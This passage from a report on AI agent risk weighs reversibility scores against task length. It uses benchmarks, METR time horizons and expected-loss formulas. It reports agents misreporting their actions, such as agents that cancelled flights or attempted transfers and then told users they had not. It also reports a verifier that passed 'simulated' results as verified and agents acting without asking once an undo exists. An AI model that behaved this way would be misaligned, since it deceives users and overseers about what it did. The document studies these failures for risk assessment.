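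The difference between the two scores shows how much the organisation relies on the agent keeping to its plan. Removing tools that the task doesn't need reduces that difference.

### The reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* proposes a score that anyone can calculate before the agent starts:

ρ(*T*) = number of available tools that only read or have an exact undo ÷ number of available tools

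With eight such tools out of ten, ρ is 0.8. The paper infers that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* compensable or irreversible actions. In this example, a 100-step run would average at least 20.

This inference assumes that the agent calls all its tools equally often. A coding agent might have four tools, for reading, editing, testing and publishing. Its ratio is 0.75, so the formula gives at least 25 publications in 100 steps, but the agent may publish only once, at the end. The formula can also underestimate. An agent with nine read-only tools and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.9, which suggests about ten emails in 100 steps, but it will send 60 if its job is to notify 60 customers. The correct figure is *n* times the share of calls that go to compensable or irreversible tools, and that share has to come from a plan or logs.

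The paper's own benchmark, StreamBench, also contradicts the formula. Its three scenarios (planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report) each have 12 to 15 steps, and the first eight are always read-only or reversible. At a ratio of 0.25, the formula gives at least 6.75 compensable or irreversible actions by step nine, but each scenario has only one by then.

### What StreamBench tested

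StreamBench measures how well an agent copes when the user changes the request partway through. The main test had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, at ratios of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The change arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. For example, after the agent sent a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. A second instance of the same model graded the result from 1 to 5.

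The paper's method, the Revision Absorber, finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and keeps the earlier work. The alternatives included restarting completely and continuing with the new request in mind. Each method had 144 runs.

| Method | Quality (1–5) | Wasted actions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
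| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Wasted actions are those the agent took before the change and then discarded. The Absorber wasted about a fifteenth as many as a full restart, with no clear difference in quality. Much of that reduction follows from the design, which always puts eight harmless steps before the first conflict. The Absorber keeps those steps, while a restart discards them.

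The quality result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 runs per method, the Absorber scored 2.07, ignoring the user's change scored 2.08, and a full restart scored 2.48, so partial rollback did not improve quality with this model.

The results at different ratios are less tidy than the theory suggests:

| Ratio | Knew the final request | Revision Absorber | Carry on | Actions wasted by a full restart |
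|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 2.78 | 10.1 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.96 | 15.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 12.1 |

The Absorber's gap behind the fully informed agent rises from 0.19 to 0.77 once some tools are no longer reversible, then narrows to 0.68 and 0.44 at the two lower ratios, so a lower ratio doesn't make a task steadily harder to adapt. (The paper's text gives a gap of 0.87 at the lowest ratio, which its table doesn't support.) At the two lower ratios, the Absorber did no better than carrying on. These results suggest that it matters whether a task has any compensable or irreversible tools, but they give little reason to prefer a task at 0.5 to one at 0.25.

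StreamBench also measures something other than autonomy risk. The agent had made no mistake when the user changed the request, and the change led to wasted work and a poorer result but no loss of money or data.

### Counting steps and locating the first one

The number of irreversible steps is a better guide than the share of tools, because it concerns what the agent will do. But a count gives the same weight to a wrong meeting time sent to one client and a wrong $50,000 transfer.

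Adding points for risk is a partial remedy. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) scores sequences of tools that reach the same goal and chooses the one with the lowest score. Each tool adds 1 point plus a risk penalty of 0, 1 or 4, for low, medium or high risk, multiplied by a weight λ. The paper sets the high penalty at 4 so that one irreversible action is never chosen over a "bounded chain" of reversible ones. If the reversible steps count as medium risk, this works only for chains of fewer than four steps. Four medium-risk steps score 4 + 4λ and one high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ, so the high-risk step is chosen however large λ is. A separate authorisation gate for high-risk tools limits the damage this can do. As a score for whole tasks, though, the points would have the same fault as counting mistakes. If Task A's steps counted as medium risk, A would collect 200 penalty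 points and B's transfer only 4.

The position of the first irreversible step shows how much of the task people can still redirect. In a further StreamBench test of 8,400 runs, which used a scripted stand-in for the model, the researchers varied when the user's change arrived. When it arrived before any compensable or irreversible action, neither the Absorber nor a full restart wasted any actions. When it arrived right after the first such action, the Absorber wasted 0.49 actions and a full restart wasted 5.33. When it arrived after the last one, they wasted 2.10 and 7.67, respectively.

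An early irreversible step also limits the steps after it. For example, if an agent orders 500 custom parts in step 2 of 20, it has to work with those parts in the remaining 18 steps. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that uncertainty about one step carries into later ones.

That second point also means that a late irreversible step is not necessarily safe, because earlier mistakes can affect it. In Task B, the agent might read the wrong invoice in step 1 and then, without making another mistake, transfer the money to the wrong supplier. If any undetected mistake in the first four steps spoils the transfer, the chance of a wrong transfer is 4.9% instead of 1%, and the expected loss is about $2,450 instead of $500. A late step gives people time to check the earlier work, but the $500 figure applies only if they do.

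### Expected unrecoverable loss

The measure that separates A from B most clearly is the expected unrecoverable loss:

*L* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · ℓᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the agent reaches step *i* and gets it wrong, including because of an earlier mistake. The loss ℓᵢ is what remains after the best available recovery, including the cost of the recovery and any harm done while people were waiting for it. The result is in money or another common unit, so severity and reversibility both affect it. To separate the two, a scorer should record each step's loss before and after recovery. For Task B's transfer, both losses are $50,000. For a payment of the same size that the company can recall for a $25 fee, they would be $50,000 and $25.

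The formula holds even when mistakes are not independent. Suppose that in 1% of runs the agent misunderstands Task A and gets all 200 steps wrong, and otherwise gets none wrong. The expected loss is still $10, although the chance of any mistake falls from 87% to 1% and a bad run loses $1,000. The formula does assume that losses from different steps can be added, which is false when one step destroys the means of recovering from another.

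An expected value can also be modest when the worst case has no limit, as with placing an order in the shopping example from Canonaco and colleagues. They leave out expected costs because their planning models contain no probabilities. But suppose half of all orders have shipped by the time the agent wants to undo them, and adding the item back to the cart fails one time in ten. Recovery then costs 7.7 on average, compared with 3 or 12 if adding the item works the first time.

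*Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) defines a similar-sounding quantity, expected recovery regret, as the difference between the agent's expected loss and that of the best possible recovery policy under the same conditions. This works well for judging an agent's skill at recovery, but it can hide irreversibility, because the regret is zero if even the best policy would have lost the $50,000.

### Rare and very large losses

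An average does not show how losses are spread across runs. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* that a workflow's expected loss stays small even when a single bad run would be a disaster, if such runs are rare enough. They add up the losses from all steps in a run and then give the worst runs more weight.

A simple version of this is to average only the worst 5% of runs. For Task A, if mistakes are independent, those runs contain five or more mistakes and cost about $27 on average. For Task B, one run in a hundred loses $50,000, so the worst five in a hundred lose $10,000 on average. B was 50 times as costly as A by expected loss and is about 370 times as costly by this measure. A bank that makes thousands of such transfers can reasonably plan around B's expected loss of $500, but a small firm that would go bankrupt after losing $50,000 should pay more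 attention to the $10,000.

Pan and colleagues also give the whole task one shared risk budget instead of a separate limit for each step. Every risky step reduces what the agent may risk later, so it can't take 200 steps that each fall just below a limit. The risk scores come from rules and a language model's judgement of how unsafe a step looks. To make the budget represent unrecoverable loss, one would have to replace those scores with estimates of ℓ.

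### Steps that are irreversible only together

If an agent deletes only a backup, the deletion is reversible because the original can be copied again. Deleting only the original is also reversible, because it can be restored from the backup. If the agent deletes both, the data is lost, but a scorer who rated each deletion from the starting state would count no irreversible steps.

Planning researchers avoid this mistake by tying reversibility to a set of states. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) makes that set an explicit part of its definition, so the same action can be reversible in one set of states and irreversible in another:

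| Copies that exist | Delete the backup | Delete the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original and backup | Reversible | Reversible |
| Original only | Nothing to delete | Irreversible |
| Backup only | Irreversible | Nothing to delete |

Whichever deletion comes second is irreversible. The scorer therefore has to rate each step based on the state in which it will run, and update that state after every step.

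Repetition can have the same effect. If a document system keeps the last ten versions of a file, an agent can undo any single edit. But after enough edits, the system discards the version that existed before the agent started.

Checking actions in pairs can miss such combinations. With a third copy offsite, deleting any two copies leaves one, but deleting all three destroys the data. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result about capabilities, that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may be able to reach it together. Its smallest example needs three capabilities joined by an "and" condition, which a graph of pairwise links cannot represent.

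*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a practical check in which software outside the model records the types of action the agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. The paper proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if, for each such outcome, the list of prohibited combinations includes at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. For the three copies, a rule against deleting any two would be sufficient, although it would block the second deletion even though that would leave one copy. The proof assumes that the system admits actions one at a time and that the list stays fixed during the session.

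Because the history covers only one session, the check could miss an agent that deletes the backup on Monday and the original on Tuesday. It would also miss a backup that a colleague had deleted. It is safer to check before each deletion whether another usable copy exists.

### Error rates at irreversible steps

The two-task example uses the same error rate for every step. It would overstate the risk of B if agents were more careful with irreversible actions, and understate it if they were less careful. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, but neither gives an error rate that a scorer can use directly.

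Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents know when not to act. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks for 42 simulated environments and ran 17 models on them. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single changed detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting evidence, makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. The researchers checked the log for the actions that mattered and had a language model judge the agent's final message. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

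The agents showed no clear sign of extra care when a mistake would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that called for a change and 61.8% of those that called only for information. The judge classed 63% and 62% of the responses, respectively, as refusals. The comparison doesn't isolate irreversible actions, because many changes are easy to undo, but it gives a scorer reason not to assume that an agent becomes more careful by itself.

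In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those the researchers analysed, the agent also took the action and then told the user that it had not or could not. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the tasks that called for a change, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. A refusal in the final message therefore does not show that the agent took no action, so anyone estimating *p* should count the actions in the log.

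Better recognition of risk might not solve this. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered the internal states of three open-weight models so that the models judged that an action should be blocked. This barely changed the models' preference for taking the action.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reversibility more directly. In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name, but two reservations match, so the agent should ask which one the user means. In most of the experiments, the tool description presented cancellation as permanent. For 13 agents, the researchers repeated three of the conditions with a description that presented it as reversible at any time, and added a tool for reversing it. Each agent had 80 runs per condition, except for one agent that had 79 in one condition.

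Some agents then acted more often without asking. When the request named a unique reservation before the ambiguous one, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. When the search tool's description included a warning that it returned only the first match, three agents acted 29 to 38 points more often. In the third condition, the search showed one reservation along with a total count of two. Twelve agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the other reservation in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

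For those agents, a single error rate would overstate the risk of an irreversible step and understate that of a reversible one. Adding an undo can also reduce losses less than expected, because the agents then act without asking more often. Suppose an agent acts without asking on 40% of ambiguous requests and is wrong each time, and a wrong cancellation costs $1,000. The expected loss per request is $400. Now the company adds an undo that costs $50 per use, and the agent acts without asking on 80% of ambiguous requests. If it always tells the user what it did, so that every mistake is undone, the expected loss falls to $40. If it tells the user only half the time, and nobody notices the other mistakes before it is too late, the expected loss is 0.8 × (0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $1,000) = $420, slightly more than without the undo. These costs are invented, but the change in behaviour is within the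 range that Zhao and colleagues measured.

The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never acted when the search listed or counted a second reservation. The researchers did not test them with a reversible action, so nobody knows whether being able to undo an action makes current models less careful.

Error rates also depend on what people say to the agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents undo correct, verified work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake, so the rollback itself is the harmful act. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the researchers tried a gate that held back destructive calls until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed again. The gate cut this over-correction by about 72%, and an instruction to find evidence first, with no gate, cut it by about 69%. A scorer who measured error rates only with polite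 and accurate users would miss these mistakes.

### How well anyone can know the error rate

For Task B to have the same expected loss as Task A, the agent would have to get the transfer wrong no more than once in 5,000 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 15,000 test transfers without a mistake, under conditions close to real use. Few organisations will run such a test, and those that do would have to repeat it after each change of model.

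Anyone scoring a task with a large irreversible step should therefore state the assumed error rate and give a range. For Task B, the range might be $500 to $2,450, depending on whether anyone checks the earlier steps. They should also list the worst possible action, because that entry doesn't depend on an error rate nobody has measured.

The step-by-step losses also show where human approval is worth requiring. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong transfers, one approval in Task B reduces the expected loss by $450. In Task A, the same reviewer would have to check 200 steps to save at most $10.

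## Whether reversibility should be scored separately from task length

Task A, the record clean-up, had 40 times as many steps as task B, the $50,000 transfer, but one-fiftieth of the expected loss. Length is still the most familiar way to describe what agents can do, largely because of METR's time horizon. Planners who already know each task's length need a reason to score reversibility as well, especially since people so often disagree about how to label it.

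### What METR's time horizon measures

To set the human working time of most of its test tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the human working time and *p* is the agent's probability of success. METR fits α and β separately for each model, and the 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5.

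METR's task length describes how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent takes, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Paying a thousand invoices would likewise have a task length of a few minutes, even though an agent could send a thousand payments to the wrong accounts.

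The tests also leave out consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes METR's setting as idealised, with no human interaction and no real-world effects. An agent that fails by deleting a test database gets the same score as one that fails by giving up.

The table gives 50% time horizons from METR's current set of 228 tasks. The first three come from METR's release of that set, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

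| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

The intervals widen because the set has too few tasks that the stronger models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

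All these models are behind the leading ones of late 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, but that figure comes from a different capability index, not from running the models on METR's tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on work that required judgment. They also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

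### How well length predicts failure

A time horizon predicts only roughly how often an agent will get a step wrong, and its predictions are least accurate at the low error rates that matter for irreversible actions. This limits its usefulness for assessing autonomy risk.

Task B needed an error rate of 1 in 5,000 to be as safe as task A. If METR's curve held exactly and the odds of success halved each time a task doubled in length, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of about seven minutes. It would reach the 99.98% that task B needed only on tasks of about nine seconds. Nobody has checked whether the curve holds at such high success rates. METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

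The human times are uncertain as well. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expects to take a person eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all the task times are expert estimates, used where METR had no valid measurement.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In METR's results for 26 models, difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These data give little support for assuming that a 20-minute task is much riskier than a 5-minute one.

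Naam's objection concerns the kind of work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research staff, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it may finish much sooner. The same patch can therefore count as a one-hour or one-day task, depending on who would otherwise do it, but it is equally hard to roll back either way.

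Planners also want to know whether agents are more likely to fail late in a task, because irreversible steps such as paying, sending and deploying often come at the end. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that time-horizon curves cannot support the inference, made by some analysts, that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

The average risk of failure per minute can fall over time even if the risk never changes within any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure in each minute of human working time, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. The average risk is 5.5% in the first minute. Among runs that have not failed after 30 minutes, it is about 1.5%, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks.

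Running the same task repeatedly can help distinguish the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs should both succeed at length *t* as often as a single run succeeds at length 2*t*. In METR's older data, the curve for two successes was less than one doubling of task length away from the single-run curve for all five frontier models, which would mean that the risk rises during a task. But this result, from Zhao, depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human times. It could also mean that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. Planners therefore have no good reason yet to treat a late irreversible step as safer than an early one.

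### How autonomy scales treat reversibility

Scales of autonomy mostly describe how agents are supervised, so they don't fully cover what the time horizon leaves out. Feng and colleagues grade an agent by its user's role. Reversibility can enter at the approver level, where the agent involves the user only in risky situations or ones the developer has specified in advance. If one developer specified every permanent deletion and another specified every purchase above €100, both agents would have the same level.

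In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring the orchestration code, the program that runs an agent and connects it to its tools, for impact and oversight. An assessor can do this without running the agent, which avoids the cost and danger of a live test. The code can show that an agent is allowed to delete a storage volume without approval, but not whether the hosting company keeps another copy, so the assessor has to check separately whether the data could be recovered.

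Anthropic's study comes closest to measuring the properties side by side. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

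| Kind of call | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that systems are healthy | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Disguised back doors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Autonomy and risk clearly do not rise together in these examples, although the researchers chose them as extremes. The researchers also suspect that many of the riskiest calls were tests, and they could not tell whether the trades were real.

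Claude judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. A meeting reminder can't be unsent either, but reminders averaged only 1.7 for risk. The risk score is closer to a measure of severity than of reversibility, so it can't replace a separate reversibility score.

The 0.8% seems low compared with the 21% of tools that are irreversible in Waghmare and Sufi's registry. But it is a share of calls rather than tools, and an agent may read fifty files for every email it sends. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many edits easy to undo. Claude judged each call from its context, so it could have missed safeguards elsewhere. The share may be quite different for agents that handle payments or customer service.

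### The case for separate scores

A long run can change very little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 agent actions, but only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. An administrator could change the name back, and a second message could correct the first.

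Failure can also make a task longer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated errors may turn a task that needs 20 operations into one that takes 80. The number of steps in an agent's log therefore partly reflects how often the agent got stuck, and a planner can't know that number before the run.

A more general argument for a separate score comes from economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the decision to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Development can't be reversed, while preservation leaves both choices open until people know more. They showed that the expected benefit of development has to be reduced by the value of the option it destroys, even if the decision-maker is risk-neutral.

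The same reasoning applies to an agent's action. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 60 otherwise. If nobody can undo the mistake, the action is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

If somebody can always undo it at a cost of 2, the action is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8

Being able to undo the action is therefore worth 5.8, nearly twice as much as the irreversible action itself. The probability of a mistake and the number of steps are the same with or without the undo.

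In this example, a perfect check that stopped the action whenever it would go wrong would raise the action's value to 9, whether or not the action could be undone. The check is worth 6 to the operator if the action is irreversible, but only 0.2 if it can be undone. An operator who knew only the length of the task would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

### The case against separate scores

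People who prefer a single measure can reply that long tasks tend to collect irreversible steps. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and each call is independent of the others, the chance that a task of 200 calls contains at least one is

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

A task of 20 calls has about a 15% chance of including at least one irreversible call. On this view, task length already provides much of the information that a separate reversibility score would, and it is easier to obtain than reversibility labels. In a sample of tools, a reviewer's labels matched a registry's for only half.

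This calculation relies heavily on the assumption that each call in a task is independent of the others. If a tenth of tasks contained all the irreversible calls, at a rate of 8% of their calls, the average would still be 0.8%, but the chance that a random 200-call task has an irreversible step would fall from 80% to 10%. Irreversible calls probably do cluster in certain jobs, such as notifying customers. Anthropic's data can't show how strongly they cluster, because the company has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions.

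An irreversible step isn't necessarily a mistake. If 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible and it gets 1% of its calls wrong, regardless of type, the chance of at least one wrong irreversible call in 200 is about 1.6%. If only 0.01% of calls were irreversible, the same 200-call task would have only a 2% chance of containing any irreversible call, right or wrong. A planner can therefore use task length to estimate how many chances the agent has to do lasting harm only after somebody has estimated how common irreversible actions are in that kind of work.

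A stronger objection to treating the two properties separately is that length delays detection. If people notice a share *q* of the mistakes before it is too late, the action in the example is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (2*q* + 60(1 − *q*)) = 3 + 5.8*q*

With *q* = 0.5, the value falls from 8.8 to 5.9, so slow detection removes half the benefit of the undo. A reversibility score that ignored detection would overstate how reversible this action is.

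Anthropic's study gives some reason to expect less detection in complex tasks. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified tool calls as having human involvement when they had none. The researchers suggest that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Less approval need not mean less oversight, however. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

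### When errors enter and when they surface

Wang and colleagues studied delay more directly by tracing the errors in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In most of the runs, the systems were trying to answer research questions, and the rest mainly involved programming. For each run, the annotator identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, followed it through later steps and judged which safeguards could have caught it.

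A separate instance of Claude annotated each run by reading the entire log and filling in a 38-field form. The paper reports no agreement rate with human annotators who used the same form. As a partial check, the researchers compared Claude's annotations for 88 runs with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs and came within one step in 52. Some difference was to be expected, because the earliest fault and the decisive step may differ.

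In those 88 runs, the faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. The gap was longer, in steps, in the longer runs, which seems to support the claim that length delays detection. One system's runs had a median length of 33 steps and a median gap of 18 steps, while another's had a median length of 9 steps and a gap of 5.

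But the method makes a large gap almost unavoidable. It dates the visible failure to the step at which the system gave its wrong final answer, or to the end of the run, so an early error that nobody corrects will always have a long gap. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed an early error and fixed it. The figures therefore describe how long an uncorrected error can influence an agent's work, but not when a person watching the run would have noticed it.

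Other results suggest that the people or software checking an agent may not need to wait for a failure to detect an error. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of those. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. A reviewer who read the logs during the run could in principle have caught errors sooner without shortening the task.

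Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These are Claude's judgments, and nobody reran the agents to test them. If they are right, planners should not assume that reversing a mistake will keep it from happening again.

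The study can't be used to estimate how much lasting harm long runs cause, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or third-party system. The 98-action run with the renamed account is not part of this sample. Many of the 95 runs were long failures with no outside effects. This is some evidence that task length and reversibility can vary separately, but it is mostly a consequence of choosing benchmarks that run in sandboxes.

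### Two scores and a term for detection

A middle position keeps the two scores and adds a term for how they interact. Let *D* be the time between an action and the moment someone notices a mistake and starts to fix it, and let *W* be the recovery window. The chance of catching the mistake in time is *q* = P(*D* < *W*), and the expected loss from the action is

*p* · [*q* · ℓ_recovered + (1 − *q*) · ℓ_unrecovered]

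As before, *p* is the probability of a mistake and ℓ is the loss that remains. Here ℓ has two values, one with a timely recovery and one without. Task length can affect *p* and *D*, while the systems the agent acts on determine *W* and both values of ℓ.

Under this formula, the interaction matters most when the detection delay and the recovery window are of similar length. If an action has no recovery window, *q* is 0 and faster detection doesn't help. If a file system keeps every version forever, *q* is close to 1 however long the task is, provided somebody eventually notices.

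Suppose the action worth 3 if irreversible and 8.8 if always undone has a recovery window of two hours. Suppose also that mistakes are equally likely at any point in the run, and that a reviewer finds every mistake that has already happened.

| Running time of the task | Caught in time with one review at the end | Value of the action | Value with a review every two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
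| 6 hours | 33% | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 24 hours | 8% | 3.5 | 8.8 |

Longer tasks lose most of the benefit of the undo when the only review comes at the end, but running time makes no difference when there is a review every two hours. The loss comes from the interval between reviews, which the operator can change without splitting up the work. Human working time would be an even worse guide to *D* than running time, because an agent may take one hour to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours, or spend a whole day waiting on one that takes a person five minutes.

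The recovery window should start when the agent takes the action that may need reversing, not when it makes the underlying error. If an agent reads the wrong account number early in a run and sends the payment at the end, the window for recalling the payment opens only when the agent sends it.

The middle position is difficult to apply mainly because detection time is hard to measure. Logs give detection times only for the mistakes people found, so an average taken from them will be too short. An operator could plant harmless mistakes in a test copy and record how long reviewers take to notice. If that is too much work, the operator can get most of the benefit by scoring an action as if it had no recovery whenever the interval between reviews is longer than the recovery window.

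Multiplying length and irreversibility into a single number would give a low score to any short task, however permanent its effects. The PocketOS deletion was one call within a routine job, and it would have scored lower than a week of reversible edits. Separate scores also show what would reduce the risk. A long task with recoverable effects may need more frequent reviews or a longer recovery window, while a short irreversible one needs a check before the agent acts.

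### Four tasks on two axes

The table gives a task length and a reversibility class for four kinds of work. These values are illustrative, and the classes are those of Waghmare and Sufi, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). In a proof search, an agent looks for a mathematical proof that a program can verify. In an interpretability experiment, it studies which computations inside a model produce the model's behaviour.

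| Task | Human working time | Bare class | Remaining class with safeguards | How people notice a mistake | When recovery ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Weeks or months | R1, if it changes only its own saved files | R1 | The proof checker rejects a faulty step, usually within minutes | When somebody deletes the saved files |
| Sandboxed interpretability experiment | Days | R4, if the agent can reach the internet | R1, with no network access and regular checkpoints | A colleague repeats the experiment, perhaps weeks later | When the system deletes the checkpoint |
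| Patching a live system | An hour | R3, because it can interrupt a service | R2, with a tested rollback and a gradual release | Monitoring finds a crash in minutes, but wrong data may take days | When customers' new data depend on the patch |
| Automated laboratory work | Days or weeks | R4 for unique samples, R3 otherwise | R2, if the laboratory keeps spare material | Often only when the results arrive | When the last usable sample is gone |

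Proof search is the longest of these tasks and patching the shortest. A planner who judged risk by length would supervise the proof search most closely, although it has the least to undo. An agent could reasonably search for a proof unattended for weeks, as long as the operator caps its computing budget and a person approves anything it publishes.

If the agent has no network access, most mistakes in the interpretability experiment waste only computing time. But restoring a checkpoint can't reverse what people have already done based on a wrong conclusion. If the agent wrongly reports that a model has no dangerous tendency and the company releases the model, deleting the report doesn't undo the release. The operator should therefore score the use of the result as a separate step.

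Detection time matters most in patching. Suppose a patch changes how an online shop stores addresses. If the shop crashes, monitoring raises an alarm and the agent restores the old version within minutes. If the patch drops flat numbers instead, nobody may notice until parcels come back a week later. Restoring the old database would then erase a week of orders, so staff would have to repair the addresses one by one. Both mistakes come from the same hour of work and the same rollback is available for both, but the address error is much harder to undo because it was found later.

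The case for using task length is strongest in laboratory work. A cell culture may take two weeks to reveal a mistake from the first day, and by then the robot may have used the same wrong liquid on every later plate. Even so, the most useful safeguard is to freeze part of each sample before the robot starts. The experiment takes just as long, but the laboratory can repeat the work if it discovers a mistake late.

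Waiting for approval can also have irreversible effects. While a security patch waits for a person to review it, an intruder may use the weakness to copy customer records, which a later patch can't undo. Arrow and Fisher's argument for caution assumes that waiting keeps both choices open. For an urgent patch, the operator has to score the delay like the action, by what could happen in the meantime and whether anyone could undo it.
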